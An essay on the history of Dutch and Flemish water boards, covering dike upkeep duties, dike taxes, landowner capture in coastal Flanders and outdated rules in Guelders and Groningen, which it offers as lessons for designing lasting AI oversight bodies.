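# Lessons from centuries-old water boards for lasting AI oversight

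## Water boards, AI oversight and the problem of upkeep

A water board is a public body whose only task is to manage the water in one area. It usually has its own tax and inspectors. The first Dutch boards appeared in Holland and Utrecht in the twelfth century, when farming communities on newly drained land found that they depended on the same dams and dikes. Some boards have lasted for centuries. Others ran short of money, served a few rich owners or kept rules that no longer fitted the land. An AI oversight body is an organisation that tests, inspects or regulates advanced AI systems on behalf of people outside the company that builds them. Such bodies are new. *Foundations for the Future* (2021), a paper on building institutions for AI, found few government bodies devoted to AI.

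Water boards and AI oversight both depend on upkeep, the repeated inspection and repair that keeps a protective system working after it is built. A dike needs money and labour every year, but the storm surge it has to stop may not come for decades. Soens (2011) describes flood control on the North Sea coast of medieval Flanders as a permanent and very large investment of both. An owner who skips the repairs keeps the money now. If a surge strong enough to test the dike has a 2% chance of coming in any one year, the owner has about an 82% chance of getting through ten years of neglect without a flood, and about a 55% chance of getting through thirty. When the flood comes, it covers the neighbours' fields too, because water that enters through one weak stretch spreads behind the sound ones.

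A decade without a flood is weak evidence that a dike is sound, so someone has to inspect it. In 1731 Dutch dike managers discovered that shipworms had gnawed, below the waterline, through the rows of wooden piles that shielded their dikes, making tens of kilometres of protection worthless. According to *De Nederlandse waterhuishouding en waterstaatsorganisatie tot aan de moderne tijd* (1988), a survey of Dutch water management before modern times, the land stayed dry only because no extreme surge came in the next few years. The managers used that time to cover the outer slopes with boulders.

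### How landholders kept up a medieval dike

The early Dutch and Frisian communities relied on a labour duty instead of a dike budget, requiring each landholder to personally maintain an assigned stretch of dike. The local community divided its dikes, ditches and roads into proportional stretches and attached one or more of them to each farm. The duty went with the land, so a new owner took it over. *Juridische verkaveling van publieke taken*, a study of dike upkeep in the Dutch peat districts between the eleventh and thirteenth centuries, calls this a "double allotment", in which the community gave out rights to use land and tied a share of the common task to each.

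The Frisians put the principle into a dike law, which Johnston (1995), in *'Ene zie borch tho bouwenn...'*, dates to about the first half of the thirteenth century. The law required every rod of dike (a few metres) to equal the next. According to a reading Johnston quotes, it bound farms well inland as well as those beside the sea. That matters for fairness because the dike kept inland farmers dry too.

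Inspectors then went along the dike and judged each stretch, an inspection the Dutch still call the *schouw*. In a village, the local law officer led the check and prosecuted the negligent, while men called *heemraden* gave the verdicts. *De Nederlandse waterhuishouding en waterstaatsorganisatie tot aan de moderne tijd* describes a charter of 1284, for a district near Vianen, that made these verdicts enforceable. If the heemraden rejected a stretch, they could wait in the nearest inn, eating and drinking at the defaulter's expense, until the repair satisfied them. The charter also set a fine of five shillings for a whole village district that failed in its duty. The inn bill was arguably the better penalty, because it grew with every day of delay and stopped when the work was done.

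If a landholder still did nothing, the authorities could have the work done and recover the cost from his land. This power appears in Rijnland, the area around Leiden, in a 1226 arrangement for seven planned drainage sluices. The sluice keepers were liable for overdue upkeep with their real estate. People in the area already regarded this as customary law, and it remains central to Dutch water law.

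An owner who could not pay at all lost the land. In Humsterland, then an island off the Groningen coast, an owner no longer able to maintain a stretch of dike gave it up along with the parcel next to it, under a procedure in the dike law that Johnston calls "spade-pitching". Soens's *Explaining deficiencies of water management in the late medieval Flemish coastal plain* describes a "right of abandon" in Flanders, which let the count take land from any owner unable or unwilling to pay for upkeep or repair, without waiting for the owner to offer it. The count usually let one or more important landowners run the works, collect the taxes and keep the land of those who had not paid.

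Forfeiture was meant to keep the dike whole by ensuring that each stretch had an owner who could maintain it, even after a bankruptcy. But the counts often invoked forfeiture after storm surges, when repair bills were highest, and small owners could lose their farms. The people in charge of the repairs gained land whenever a neighbour failed to pay.

Together, these rules meant that owners faced consequences for neglect at the next inspection, rather than only in a rare flood. An owner might well gamble on a 2% yearly risk, but it made much less sense to gamble on an inspection that was certain to come and would end with an inn bill. A separate rule required all inhabitants to help during a breach, regardless of whose stretch had given way.

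### From labour duty to dike tax

The labour duty suited farmers who worked their own land. It worked less well once landowners lived in towns, and it could ruin the people whose stretch of dike broke. The alternative was a dike tax on land, paid in money, which a board used to hire others for the upkeep.

Flanders made the change early, and by the end of the thirteenth century its water boards levied a uniform land tax and hired day labourers or contractors. Soens attributes the timing to land ownership. Townspeople and religious houses were buying more of the land and leasing it out for short terms, but owners, not tenants, still bore the cost of water control. An abbey or a merchant in Bruges did not want to send someone out to dig every spring, and a tax let them pay for the work instead.

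In Holland the change came later and through the courts. During the fifteenth century, communities responsible for outer dikes tried to make the regional boards pay for breaches permanently. In Rijnland they succeeded in the sixteenth century, after a series of lawsuits, and the cost of other exceptional repairs gradually shifted in the same way. *De Nederlandse waterhuishouding en waterstaatsorganisatie tot aan de moderne tijd* connects this with a change in how the boards governed themselves. They now needed money every year, which they raised by dividing a charge among the landholders, and the main landholders gained the right to approve both the charge and the accounts.

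Under the labour duty, a landholder had to be on site with time and tools, but could do much of the work in months when the farm was quiet. A dike tax had to be paid in cash by a deadline, which in Flanders fell two or three weeks after the demand. Large owners with cash were better off under the tax. Soens argues that smallholders with plenty of labour and little money were worse off, though they could earn some of the tax back for as long as the board hired local labourers.

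The tax helps the dike itself because a board with money can hire skilled contractors, hold the whole line to one standard, and close a breach too large for any single farm. The drawback is that upkeep depends on a budget, which people can cut. Neglect may then begin as a slightly lower tax rate that every payer welcomes, whereas under the labour duty one identifiable farmer is responsible for each neglected stretch.

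The labour duty still exists. In a public notice in March 2026, the Dutch water board Hoogheemraadschap De Stichtse Rijnlanden told owners of land on the dike along the Nederrijn and Lek that it would inspect the dike from 7 April (*Dijkschouw start vanaf 7 april*, 2026). By then, the owners had to have reseeded bare patches, cleared driftwood and levelled molehills, and the board warned that it would act at once against violations.

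### Rijnland, a board that supervised

Rijnland, the usual example of an early supervising board, already had inspectors at work in 1226, when it was a league of about fifteen communities. Its usual founding date of 1255 is a little misleading, because that is the date of a charter from Count William II of Holland, which TeBrake, in *Managing Water in an Urban Land*, calls the board's so-called "Magna carta". That name fits better than "commission" because the charter limited the count's power over a body that already existed. According to the summary in Oud Leiden's *Hoogheemraadschap Rijnland*, a collection of local records, he agreed not to interfere with water works in Rijnland without the consent of its heemraden.

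In a dispute with Haarlem and Leiden around 1443, the board members traced their authority to Count Floris V. They later moved the board's origin back to William, according to *Verspreide geschriften*, a volume of essays on legal history. Floris's charter is in some ways the more useful one for studying institutions. Oud Leiden records that it provided for the count's bailiff and the heemraden to inspect the dam in the river Spaarne every year. The heemraden chose their own successors, and the count confirmed them by oath within six weeks. This protected the board from a ruler who wanted to fill it with friends, but it gave the farmers behind the dike no vote on who joined.

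For its first few centuries Rijnland mostly judged and inspected, while the villages did the work. An AI oversight body also inspects what others make, so it resembles early Rijnland more than it resembles a board that builds its own dikes. Rijnland's authority depended on having something to withhold. The village of Hogeveen had long refused its share of the common works, and by 1449 the heemraden were threatening to dam off its drainage. They agreed to wait until the inspection of February 1450 if the villagers paid the land charge at their neighbours' rate and followed the rules on peat digging, including posting a bond (Oud Leiden has the decision).

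### How upkeep fails

Upkeep can fail because nobody pays for it. It can also fail while the body in charge still meets, spends and inspects. Three terms describe how this second kind of failure happens. In the table, a frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models.

| Term | Meaning | Water example | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upkeep | Repeated inspection and repair that keeps a protective system working | Landholders mend the turf on the dike before each spring inspection | Testers examine every new model and replace tests that have become too easy |
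| Drift | Rules stay the same while circumstances change, so that the rules stop doing their job | Farmers keep their ditches clear, but the land has sunk too low to drain | A law covers only models trained with a fixed amount of computing power, and developers learn to build dangerous ones with less |
| Mission creep | A body takes on other aims, which draw money and attention from its original task | A dike board takes on roads, and the roads use up the repair money | A testing body takes on promoting the national AI industry, and its best testers move to that work |
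| Capture | A body comes to serve a narrow group instead of the people it protects | The few owners who pay most of the tax hold spending below what the dike needs | A body that relies on frontier developers for money and access softens its findings |

The first settlers of Rijnland's peat bogs dug shallow ditches that drained by gravity. But peat shrinks as it drains, over time losing as much as 90% of its volume, and dry peat oxidises. By the end of the Middle Ages most of the raised bogs in Rijnland had sunk to sea level or below, TeBrake reports, and the farmers there needed dams, sluices and, increasingly, windmills. Because drainage itself had caused the sinking, the fields could still have ended up wet even if every farmer had kept his ditch in perfect order.

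A second task amounts to mission creep only if it takes money or attention from the first. The Blankenberge board near Bruges had road repair among its duties by the late fifteenth century, which would be mission creep only if the roads drew resources away from the dikes. Drift and capture are harder to tell apart. Drift can happen while everyone acts honestly, whereas capture means that somebody gains at the expense of the people the dike protects. Some cases fall between the two, as when a rule goes out of date by accident and the people who profit from it then block its revision.

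### AI oversight and the state of the comparison

*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of AI governance across jurisdictions, names expert oversight, auditing and enforcement as the purposes of AI governance bodies. An AI oversight body tests models, checks whether developers follow the rules and acts when they do not. It has to repeat this work because developers replace their models, old tests reveal little about the new models, and experienced testers leave.

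No published work appears to apply the history of water boards to AI oversight. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) looks to history for design lessons, but it addresses whether a single global institution should govern AI. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (2023) applies a framework from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist known for studying how communities manage shared resources, to human oversight of AI. The Dutch study of "double allotment" also builds on Ostrom, but it compares medieval dike duties with a modern policy that makes employers responsible for getting their former workers back into jobs. Corbett-Nolan (2026), in *Ancient governance lessons for modern public services*, asks what Britain's National Health Service could learn from the Dutch boards.

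In published work on water boards and AI, the boards appear as users of the technology. STOWA's *AI aan zet in het waterbeheer* (2025) describes drones that search for cracks, and Digital Government's *Impact Analysis AI for Provinces and Water Authorities* (2025) explains what the European Union's AI Act requires of the boards. The comparison between water boards and AI oversight is therefore this reference's own argument, and it needs more scrutiny than an established one would.

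The analogy between water boards and AI oversight has some weak points. A dike inspector could see a bare patch from the path, but an AI inspector may need the developer's permission, or a law, to examine a model at all. A farmer who neglected his stretch of dike endangered his own fields as well as everyone else's, whereas a developer may not bear much of the harm its model does. Peat also sank over centuries, so the boards had a long time to notice, but AI changes within months.

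### Four questions for each case

A board with its own tax does not have to compete with defence or schools for its budget, as Ford School's *Dutch water governance* notes of the modern Dutch boards. But whoever supplies most of the money has a reason to want a low bill.

Andries Vierlingh, a dike reeve (the head of a dike board) who wrote a treatise on dikes shortly before 1580, complained that posts like his often went to friends or to the highest bidder, and that such men knew as much about building dikes as a sow knows about eating with a spoon.

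Oversight depends partly on who inspects and what they can do about what they find. From 1540, Holland put peat digging under the supervision of water boards and village authorities. Diggers also had to pay into funds, including one for draining the lakes they left behind. Many of those lakes are still there, which *De Nederlandse waterhuishouding en waterstaatsorganisatie tot aan de moderne tijd* takes as proof that compliance fell short.

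Dutch water law grew quickly in the Middle Ages through charters, local ordinances and court rulings. Under the Dutch Republic, from the late sixteenth century to the end of the eighteenth, it continued without fundamental reform while the land kept sinking.

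## Coastal Flanders, 1280–1570: large landowners and the dike budget

The water boards around Bruges adopted a dike tax early, and their yearly accounts go back to the 1280s. The sea broke in repeatedly between the late thirteenth century and the late sixteenth, and 45 parishes disappeared in Zeeland Flanders, the part of the coast that now belongs to the Netherlands. The system of boards survived the floods, but control of it passed to fewer and richer people. Soens, a historian who reconstructed the boards' finances from their archives, argues that these people spent too little on the dikes. The evidence for the change in control is strong, but its link to the floods is harder to establish.

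### An assembly that argued

By the middle of the sixteenth century, the district around Bruges had about 128 water boards. The smallest covered perhaps five or ten hectares, while Blankenberge, the largest, covered more than 17,000. Each board had a general assembly of landowners, which set the tax, audited the accounts and chose the officers. Two to five "sluice masters" ran the works with a clerk-treasurer. Dike aldermen inspected the dikes and ditches and judged disputes.

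Water boards taxed land by area but counted only a fraction of the area of higher land that drained easily. According to *De spade in de dijk?* (Soens 2009), this tax supplied about 92% of the Blankenberge board's income between 1285 and 1570. No city or prince paid a fixed share before the seventeenth century, so the budget was roughly what the landowners would agree to pay.

Early on, the assembly could hold a real debate. In the spring of 1407 one of Blankenberge's sluices was failing, and the owners met at least five times about it between April and June. Soens (2006), in *Polders zonder poldermodel?*, traces the debate through the board's accounts. The owners first sent a committee to inspect the sluice. When the sluice masters presented their design for a new one, Jan Clayaert proposed another, and the owners chose the sluice masters' design because it was stronger. They rejected the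 first bids as unreasonably high and sent a second committee to bargain with carpenters. Once workmen had uncovered the old sluice, some owners said it did not need replacing after all, but the assembly told the sluice masters to carry on.

Any landowner could take part in the assembly, however little he owned, but tenants and landless labourers could not, even though they lived behind the same dikes. Wealth also counted in the assembly. When the assembly of a board near Bergues, now in northern France, checked the accounts for 1406, some landowners accused the officers of inflating hours and prices. The officers replied that the other landowners outnumbered their accusers seven to one, and that many of those others were richer.

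### Fewer owners and fewer meetings

The clearest figures on ownership come from the Oude Yevene, a large board near Oostburg on the exposed Western Scheldt side of the coast. It had 41.4 landowners for every 100 hectares in 1388 and 14.3 in 1550. Over the same period, the number of people who owned less than five hectares fell from 1,289 to 303. Soens reports that the 28 largest owners held about 26% of the land in 1388 and 45% in 1550. Because the tax was proportional to land held, the 28 largest owners were paying almost half of the board's budget by 1550.

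Small owners had several reasons to give up their land. Peat digging had provided seasonal wages, but most of the peat was gone by the end of the fourteenth century. The dike tax also varied sharply from year to year. Between 1383 and 1410, owners in the Oude Yevene paid the equivalent of more than 200 litres of wheat per hectare in about one year out of three, and nearly 344 litres in 1394–95. An abbey could absorb a year like that, but a farmer with three hectares had to sell several hundred litres of grain to pay the tax, in a period of civil war and flooding. Some of those who lost their land may have stayed on as tenants, paying rent for fields their families had owned and having no place in the assembly.

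The assembly met less often over time. At Blankenberge it often met four to seven times a year in the fourteenth century, though Soens's sample also includes years with only two or three meetings. From 1488 onwards it met once in every sampled year except 1510. In 1568 the officers still consulted owners, but mostly in smaller groups. They held one general assembly, eight meetings with a limited group of owners and sixteen with the largest ones, so assemblies had probably not become rarer simply because the officers were competent enough to work alone. At nearby Reigarsvliet in 1567, small owners and the board's labourers got a drink at the inn after the assembly. The important owners had a meal at a former sluice master's house, which cost the board nine times as much.

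Local people also lost paid work. Blankenberge paid for an average of 7,386 man-days of unskilled labour a year in nine sampled accounts from 1285–1408, and 1,476 in nine accounts from 1478–1569. These averages somewhat exaggerate the fall, because 23,788 of the earlier man-days came from a single year, 1354–55. The median fell by about half, from 3,207 to 1,557.

Even the median covers only labourers the board hired directly. From the later fifteenth century the boards gave more of the work to contractors, whose men are not counted. When the island of Kadzand got a new dike in 1500, most of the contractors came from elsewhere, including Holland and the islands of Zeeland. The labour figures are therefore stronger evidence that local people lost work than that less work was done on the dikes.

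### What the owners would put back

An owner who leased out land earned the rent minus the water tax. Soens used the accounts of hospitals and an abbey that owned land in both areas to calculate the share of rent spent on water works. At Blankenberge it never exceeded 10%. In the Oude Yevene it was 20% to 30% in normal years and 40% or more in bad periods, such as the end of the fourteenth century and the third quarter of the sixteenth. Research on landlords elsewhere suggests that they rarely reinvested more than 20% of their profits. Landowners in the Oude Yevene had to contribute more than that even in an ordinary year, and rents varied much less between districts than the water tax did.

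In 1487 the abbey of St Bavo in Ghent tried to abandon its property on the island of Biervliet, where rats had been undermining the dikes. By 1553 most religious houses had given up their land in the Oude Land board on Kadzand. Soens describes a spiral in such places, in which owners limited upkeep because it was already expensive, and this made a flood more likely and the land even less worth keeping.

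The best-documented clash over money happened at Gaternisse, in the same region. In January 1565 ice and a heavy storm damaged its dikes. The officers hurried through major repairs and also raised some of the dikes. When the officers presented the bill, the largest owners called the work superfluous and the price exorbitant. In 1566 these owners forbade the officers to begin any work, even emergency repairs, without the main owners' approval. Many of them lived in Bruges or elsewhere, so it took time to bring them together, and a breach in a sea dike could widen with every tide while the officers waited.

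The owners behind the Gaternisse rule had a real grievance. Soens places Gaternisse among a handful of boards where the water tax equalled or exceeded the rent for long periods, so landlords there could lose money on their land. They had some reason to question the need for a higher dike. The board needed money from outside its own borders, and the district had no general arrangement for providing it. The owners responded by slowing down spending on the one kind of work that could not wait.

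### The Van Wulpens at Moerkerke

By the fifteenth century, large absentee owners wanted to control the budget but rarely wanted to be sluice masters, and they left the daily work to well-off villagers. At Moerkerke Zuid-over-de-Lieve, a board about ten kilometres east of Bruges, the leading villagers were the Van Wulpen family, whom Soens traces through a century of accounts. Jan van Wulpen served at least nine terms as treasurer between 1427 and 1468. A second Jan served at least fourteen between 1483 and 1506, and Vrancke, possibly his son, held office for at least eight terms in the same years. Cornelis, possibly another son, was in and out of office from 1510 to 1528. The family's land in the board's area grew from 47.6 hectares in 1470 to 82.3 hectares in 1530.

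A sluice master's yearly salary equalled only about 36 days of a skilled labourer's wages, but the connections that came with the job were worth more. Officers bought the materials, bargained with the contractors, and got to know abbeys and rich townspeople who needed someone to manage their land or lease their tithes. Assemblies and local courts kept issuing rules against fraud, which suggests that the rules did not work very well.

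The Van Wulpens were not unusual. In the two Moerkerke boards between 1455 and 1545, 27 of the 110 known office-holders served nearly ten terms or more, and together filled 58% of all terms. In the thirteenth century the worry had instead been that nobody would want the job. Under a rule from 1282, no one had to serve for more than a year against his will. By 1421 Blankenberge required a two-year break between terms, although Soens doubts that the requirement lasted long.

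This was only limited capture, because the Van Wulpens held the offices but did not control the budget. In 1438–39, when its drainage sluice was in a deplorable state, the Moerkerke board sent a messenger to Dordrecht in Holland to ask the lord of Moerkerke for his opinion. The family did weaken inspection. The second Jan served as treasurer, sluice master and dike alderman within the same two decades, so the people who inspected the works came from the same small circle as those who ordered and paid for them. That circle also depended on the absentee owners for leases and other favours. An inspector who wanted to keep a lease had little reason to tell its owner that the dike needed more money. However, the Van Wulpens lived in the area and knew its ditches, unlike an outsider serving a single year.

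### Did thrift cause the floods?

*Economic inequality and institutional adaptation in response to flood hazards* (Van Bavel, Curtis and Soens, 2018) compares coastal Flanders with two other regions and divides the Flemish record into three periods. The dates do not fit well with the simplest explanation, that rich absentee landowners took over, cut the dike budget and let the sea in.

Storm damage was limited before 1350. A surge in November 1334 broke dikes all along the coast, but the boards quickly repaired them. The worst losses came between 1350 and 1425. Surges in October 1375 and November 1404 flooded land that nobody could reclaim for decades. By 1408 the count's officials put the permanent loss along the North Sea coast at 3,025 hectares, including land buried by drifting sand. Further east, a new tidal inlet, the Braakman, submerged at least ten parishes. Yet the boards were spending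 large sums in these years, and local farmers still owned half or more of the land.

The large landowners began cutting dike spending in about the middle of the fifteenth century. Thirty-five floods are on record between 1425 and 1570, but at first they were mild and little land was permanently lost. The major exception was in 1488, when between 11,000 and 13,000 hectares flooded around the Braakman. Historians mostly blame the civil war of those years, because armies flooded land on purpose and small breaches went unrepaired.

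So landlords' austerity cannot explain 1375 or 1404. But the earlier spending may have been lower in real terms than it looks. Wages rose steeply after the Black Death, so a board could spend more money and still get less digging done. The table uses Soens's averages for Blankenberge. The tax is in groten, a Flemish silver coin, per gemet, a local measure of 0.44 hectares. The fourth column divides the tax by the wage.

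| Years | Average tax per gemet | Unskilled day wage | Days of labour the tax on 100 hectares would buy | Floods on the Flemish coast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1333–1357 | 1.74 | 1.15 | 344 | 1334, quickly repaired |
| 1358–1382 | 2.16 | 3.54 | 139 | 1375, heavy land loss |
| 1383–1407 | 2.41 | 4.44 | 123 | 1404, heavy land loss |
| 1408–1432 | 1.99 | 5.20 | 87 | 1424, local land loss |
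| 1433–1457 | 2.36 | 5.50 | 98 | Little lasting loss |
| 1458–1482 | 1.62 | 5.94 | 62 | Little lasting loss |
| 1483–1507 | 1.64 | 6.00 | 62 | 1488, during the civil war |
| 1508–1532 | 1.98 | 6.00 | 75 | 1509, 1511, 1530, 1532 |
| 1533–1557 | 3.80 | 6.86 | 126 | 1552 |
| 1558–1570 | 5.73 | 9.80 | 133 | 1570 |

Between 1333–1357 and 1383–1407 the tax rose by almost 40%, but wages nearly quadrupled, so the tax bought only about a third as much labour. Landowners were heavily taxed in this period, yet the resources going into the dikes may already have been shrinking without anyone having decided to cut them. This partly supports the explanation that thrift led to flooding, but it clears the landlords of blame for the worst losses. Thrift still doesn't explain the later pattern of flooding well. The tax bought the least labour between 1458 and 1507, when storms did little lasting damage, and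 about twice as much after 1533, when flooding was becoming a bigger problem again.

Blankenberge is also an awkward place to test the idea, because it lay behind a belt of dunes and could spread its costs over a huge area, while the worst losses happened around the Western Scheldt. Soens tracked the tax in 29 boards and found that most followed the same broad pattern, peaking around 1400 and staying lower after 1450. But average rates ranged from 7.6 to 225.4 litres of wheat per hectare. The most exposed boards charged the most and still flooded, so comparing boards would make spending look harmful.

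### Ownership or outdated rules

Soens's explanation starts with who owned the land. A farmer whose house stood behind the dike could lose more than a year's rent in a flood, while an abbey with land in several districts could compare returns and put its money elsewhere. In *Floods and money*, Soens (2011) connects the long decline in spending with the fourteenth-century crisis of small farms and treats storms as short interruptions. His sample covers about 65% of the coastal wetlands in the Bruges district, or about a quarter of coastal Flanders.

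He also identifies causes other than the landlords. The count of Flanders owned the dunes, the coast's natural barrier, and exploited them like any other part of his estate. Grazing wore down the plants that held the sand, and rabbits escaped from their warrens and spread into the dunes and dikes. No board could fix that with its dike tax. Boards also refused to help each other. Eiesluis, north of Bruges, had expensive sea dikes and poor drainage, and its neighbours would neither take its water nor contribute to its dikes. It was already seeking a merger with Reigarsvliet in 1288, but the two did not merge until 1736.

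In their joint account, van Bavel and colleagues still count the landlords as a cause but give more weight to rules that no longer fitted. They argue that the money tax worked well when the boards introduced it, because it let them raise cash quickly after a flood. After the Black Death, grain was cheap and labour expensive, which made a cash tax even harder on the small farmers who owned much of the land, but the boards kept taxing and hiring as before. In this report's terms, the losses of 1375 and 1404 fall in a period of drift, and the austerity after 1450 looks more like capture.

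Van Bavel and colleagues think the boards should have returned to labour duties after the Black Death, and that small farmers lacked the power to force the change. Their point about power is convincing, but the remedy is more speculative, since they describe no Flemish board that tried it. High wages also made a farmer's own time more valuable, so he would have given up more than before for a day of unpaid digging, except perhaps in winter.

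By the sixteenth century, many people saw that local funding had reached its limit and called for a wider hinterland to share the cost of threatened dikes. Large landowners generally resisted. The change went through in only a few places, such as Kadzand after the floods of 1530–32, and it took both a major flood and direct intervention by the Habsburg government. After those floods, owners east of the Braakman quickly recovered more than 90% of some 14,500 flooded hectares, mainly thanks to money from Antwerp merchants. But each flood moved more land from local people to outside investors.

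### Gaps in the accounts

Blankenberge's own accounts are missing for 1308–1338, 1392–1406 and 1410–1476. These gaps cover the years before the 1404 flood and most of the period in which the assembly lost its importance. Soens fills them with the tax payments of St John's Hospital in Bruges, which owned land there. Where both series survive after 1399, they match almost perfectly. But the hospital's books show only what it paid, not how the board used the money.

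The earliest accounts also leave out much of the work, because some landholders still maintained their own stretches of dike around 1300. In 1306–07 the general tax was only 0.17 groten per gemet, while owners of the 16% of taxable land that carried no labour duty paid another 1.2 groten per gemet. If the extra charge was a fair price for the labour, the duty was worth about seven times the tax. Upkeep around 1300 was therefore probably much greater than the tax suggests, and the later decline steeper.

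Dike spending affects storm damage, but storm damage also affects spending. Blankenberge's tax jumped after the storms of 1421, 1424, 1530, 1532 and 1552, so a high tax can reflect a careful board or a broken dike. A low tax is just as ambiguous. The board spent very little in the years after 1404, and Soens suggests this may have been deliberate, since costs were high elsewhere on the coast.

Historians lack a good independent measure of the storms. They have often ranked medieval surges by the flooding that followed, which depended on the state of the dikes. Flood records are also thinner before 1400, so part of the apparent rise in floods reflects better record-keeping. Van Bavel and colleagues point out, however, that what is known about stormy periods matches the dates of the floods poorly, which supports the view that dike upkeep mattered.

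The best evidence for the thrift explanation comes from after 1600. Blankenberge's yearly spending rose from the equivalent of about 18,400 days of labour in the sixteenth century to 53,800 in the seventeenth, and the standard catalogue of Dutch and Flemish floods lists only one catastrophic surge in the seventeenth century, in 1682. The board could afford this because it borrowed more and the province paid it a yearly subsidy from 1635. Even then, the big increase began with repairs after the surges of 1625 and 1627.

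## Guelders and Groningen, 1400–1800: dike rules that outlived their conditions

In the Guelders river area and in northern Groningen, dike rules that suited one kind of farming society stayed in force after that society had changed. Van Bavel and colleagues compare these two regions with coastal Flanders. Guelders lies inland among three large rivers, and northern Groningen lies on the Wadden Sea coast.

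The study tests two hypotheses. The first is that economic inequality affects how well a society copes with floods by changing how its institutions work. Institutions here are the rules on who maintains the dikes, who pays and who decides. The second is that a flood does not necessarily lead people to change those rules, because the people with the power to change them may not be the ones who need them changed.

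### How the study measured inequality and floods

Van Bavel and colleagues divided the history of the three regions into ten periods. For each period, they worked out how equally land was distributed, whether the dike rules changed and how bad the floods were. They could then compare the regions with one another, and each region with its own past.

They measured inequality in land use with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds the same amount of land and approaches 1 when one person holds it all. In western Europe between the late Middle Ages and about 1800, it ranged from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. The figures come from tax registers and lease books. They treated land ownership separately from land use because a region with very few owners could still have many tenants with farms of similar size.

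The paper grades the floods in each period as frequent or infrequent, and as high or low in severity. It counts a flood as severe if it killed more than 500 people in the region or more than 20% of the residents of one place. Medieval death counts are often missing or unreliable, so it also considers how much land and equipment a flood put out of use. The table shows the results for Guelders and Groningen.

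| Region and years | Gini coefficient for land use | How people maintained the dikes | Floods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guelders, 1400–1440 | No figure, but fairly equal | Landowners shared the cost from 1410–14 | Frequent, severe |
| Guelders, 1440–1520 | 0.74 (1456) | Tenants gave labour; tenants and landlords paid | Infrequent, mild |
| Guelders, 1520–1560 | 0.85 (1550) | More hired labour, with most costs passed to tenants | Frequent, mild |
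| Guelders, 1560–1700 | No figure, but very unequal | Much the same, at a rising cost | Frequent, severe |
| Groningen, 1500–1635 | 0.59 (1630) | Each farmer, usually an owner, mended a set stretch | Frequent, mild |
| Groningen, 1635–1725 | 0.68 and 0.71 (1721) | Each farmer, now usually a tenant, mended a set stretch | Infrequent, severe |
| Groningen, after 1725 | Above 0.85 in the nearby Oldambt (1821) | Tenants with fixed rents gained influence and invested | Infrequent, mild |

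### Guelders: mills before dikes

By the late thirteenth century, dikes lined the Guelders rivers from end to end. Drainage had made the fields sink, and the riverbeds rose because the dikes kept silt from spreading over the land. A few nobles and religious houses owned about four-fifths of the land and leased it out in smaller parcels.

Around 1400, each village tied a duty to work on the dike to particular parcels of land. Many holders then abandoned these parcels, which left dangerous weak points in the dike. Between 1410 and 1414, the local water authorities therefore took over maintenance and split the cost among landowners by how much land each had behind the dike.

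Sharing the cost did not bring immediate safety. Chroniclers recorded severe floods in 1409, 1413, 1432, 1433 and 1438. In the winter of 1433 the whole region flooded, and many people died of cold or hunger on their roofs. Van Bavel and colleagues attribute these floods to problems of transition, because the same arrangements worked well afterwards. That is possible, but the first flood came before the reform, and a run of bad winters followed by milder ones would have left a similar record.

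The chronicles for 1440 to 1520 are detailed, yet they mention only five breaches that led to flooding, none of which did much lasting damage. Tenants on family-sized farms did part of the dike upkeep, and they and their landlords paid for the rest. After a breach in 1511, citizens of Nijmegen helped repair the Waal dike and received six barrels of beer.

In the sixteenth century a small group of tenants outbid the others for leases. Farmers with 30 hectares or more, who had been almost unknown in the area, came to hold about 40% of the land. Among tenants in the west of the region, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.74 in 1456 to 0.85 in 1550.

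The dike rules stayed the same, but their effects changed. With fewer small tenants to do the work, money payments and hired labourers replaced much of the labour duty. Landlords used lease contracts to pass the costs on to tenants, who accepted because they were competing for land. The few small tenants who remained, often already in debt, were responsible for relatively long stretches of dike.

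The large landowners decided what to spend, and they favoured drainage mills over dikes because a mill made the land more productive every year, while a stronger dike helped only when the river rose. Around 1520 the region introduced a special tax on tenants to pay for mills. The rate doubled in 1532 and rose again in 1559 to three times the original. Meanwhile, according to van Bavel and colleagues, the owners neglected to build and renovate dikes.

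At least ten serious floods followed between 1520 and 1560, or one every four years, up from one every sixteen years in the period before. The study grades them as mild because they caused no catastrophe or permanent loss of land. The worst came in February 1551, when several metres of water covered the fields of the abbey of Mariënweerd, the region's largest landowner. The water returned in May, and farmers could neither sow nor graze their cattle. The abbot let tenants off half or all of their rent. Neglecting the dikes could therefore cost landlords money too, but they may have judged that the yearly gain from the mills was worth the occasional loss of rent.

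After 1560 the cost of water management doubled as a share of rents. Landholders could still abandon a parcel that carried a dike duty, which left the others with more to pay. Around 1600 the central authorities tried to replace local customs with common rules, but villages and lords held on to their traditional roles. A catastrophic flood came in 1624, and tax records from 1650 describe low-lying land that was under water for much of the winter.

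The Guelders case has two weak points. First, two Gini figures almost a century apart cannot show whether large farms came before or after the floods. Van Bavel and colleagues accept that flooding also ruined small tenants, so the influence ran both ways. Second, they claim that tenants had no say in decisions, but Brusse (2018) found in *Property, power and participation in local administration in the Dutch delta* that people in the river clay area shared power over water management regardless of how much they owned. The two accounts could both be true if villagers had a say in routine upkeep while large owners controlled the big investments, but Brusse's finding makes it less likely that landlords alone were in control.

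### Groningen: from owners to tenants

In sixteenth-century northern Groningen, most farmers owned their land and had farms of fairly similar size. They maintained the sea dike under the labour duty, and posts marked where one farmer's stretch ended and the next began. According to *Consensus en conflict* (van Tielhof, 2021), a history of water management in the Low Countries, thousands of these posts must have stood along Dutch dikes before the nineteenth century.

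The system seems to have worked. Groningen had 32 recorded floods between 1500 and 1634, but most were local and did little damage. The All Saints' flood of 1570 may have killed 6,000 people in the Netherlands, yet there is little evidence of many deaths in Hunsingo and Fivelgo, the two districts that make up northern Groningen. The flood of 1634, which Van Bavel and colleagues also cite, is weaker evidence. It killed thousands further along the coast and left no trace in the few surviving burial records from northern Groningen, but Soens, who co-wrote the study, writes in *Resilient Societies, Vulnerable People* (2018) that it spared the Dutch Republic altogether, so it hardly tested Groningen's dikes.

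During the seventeenth century, wealthy citizens and institutions from the city of Groningen bought up much of the land. By 1755 the farmers of Hunsingo owned only 24% of it. The new owners left the dike duty with their tenants, who could barely afford it once farm prices fell after 1650. When smallholders gave up, their stretches of dike passed to the remaining farmers, some of whom became responsible for ten or more. The city paid nothing towards the dikes until the second half of the century, and only part of its share after that.

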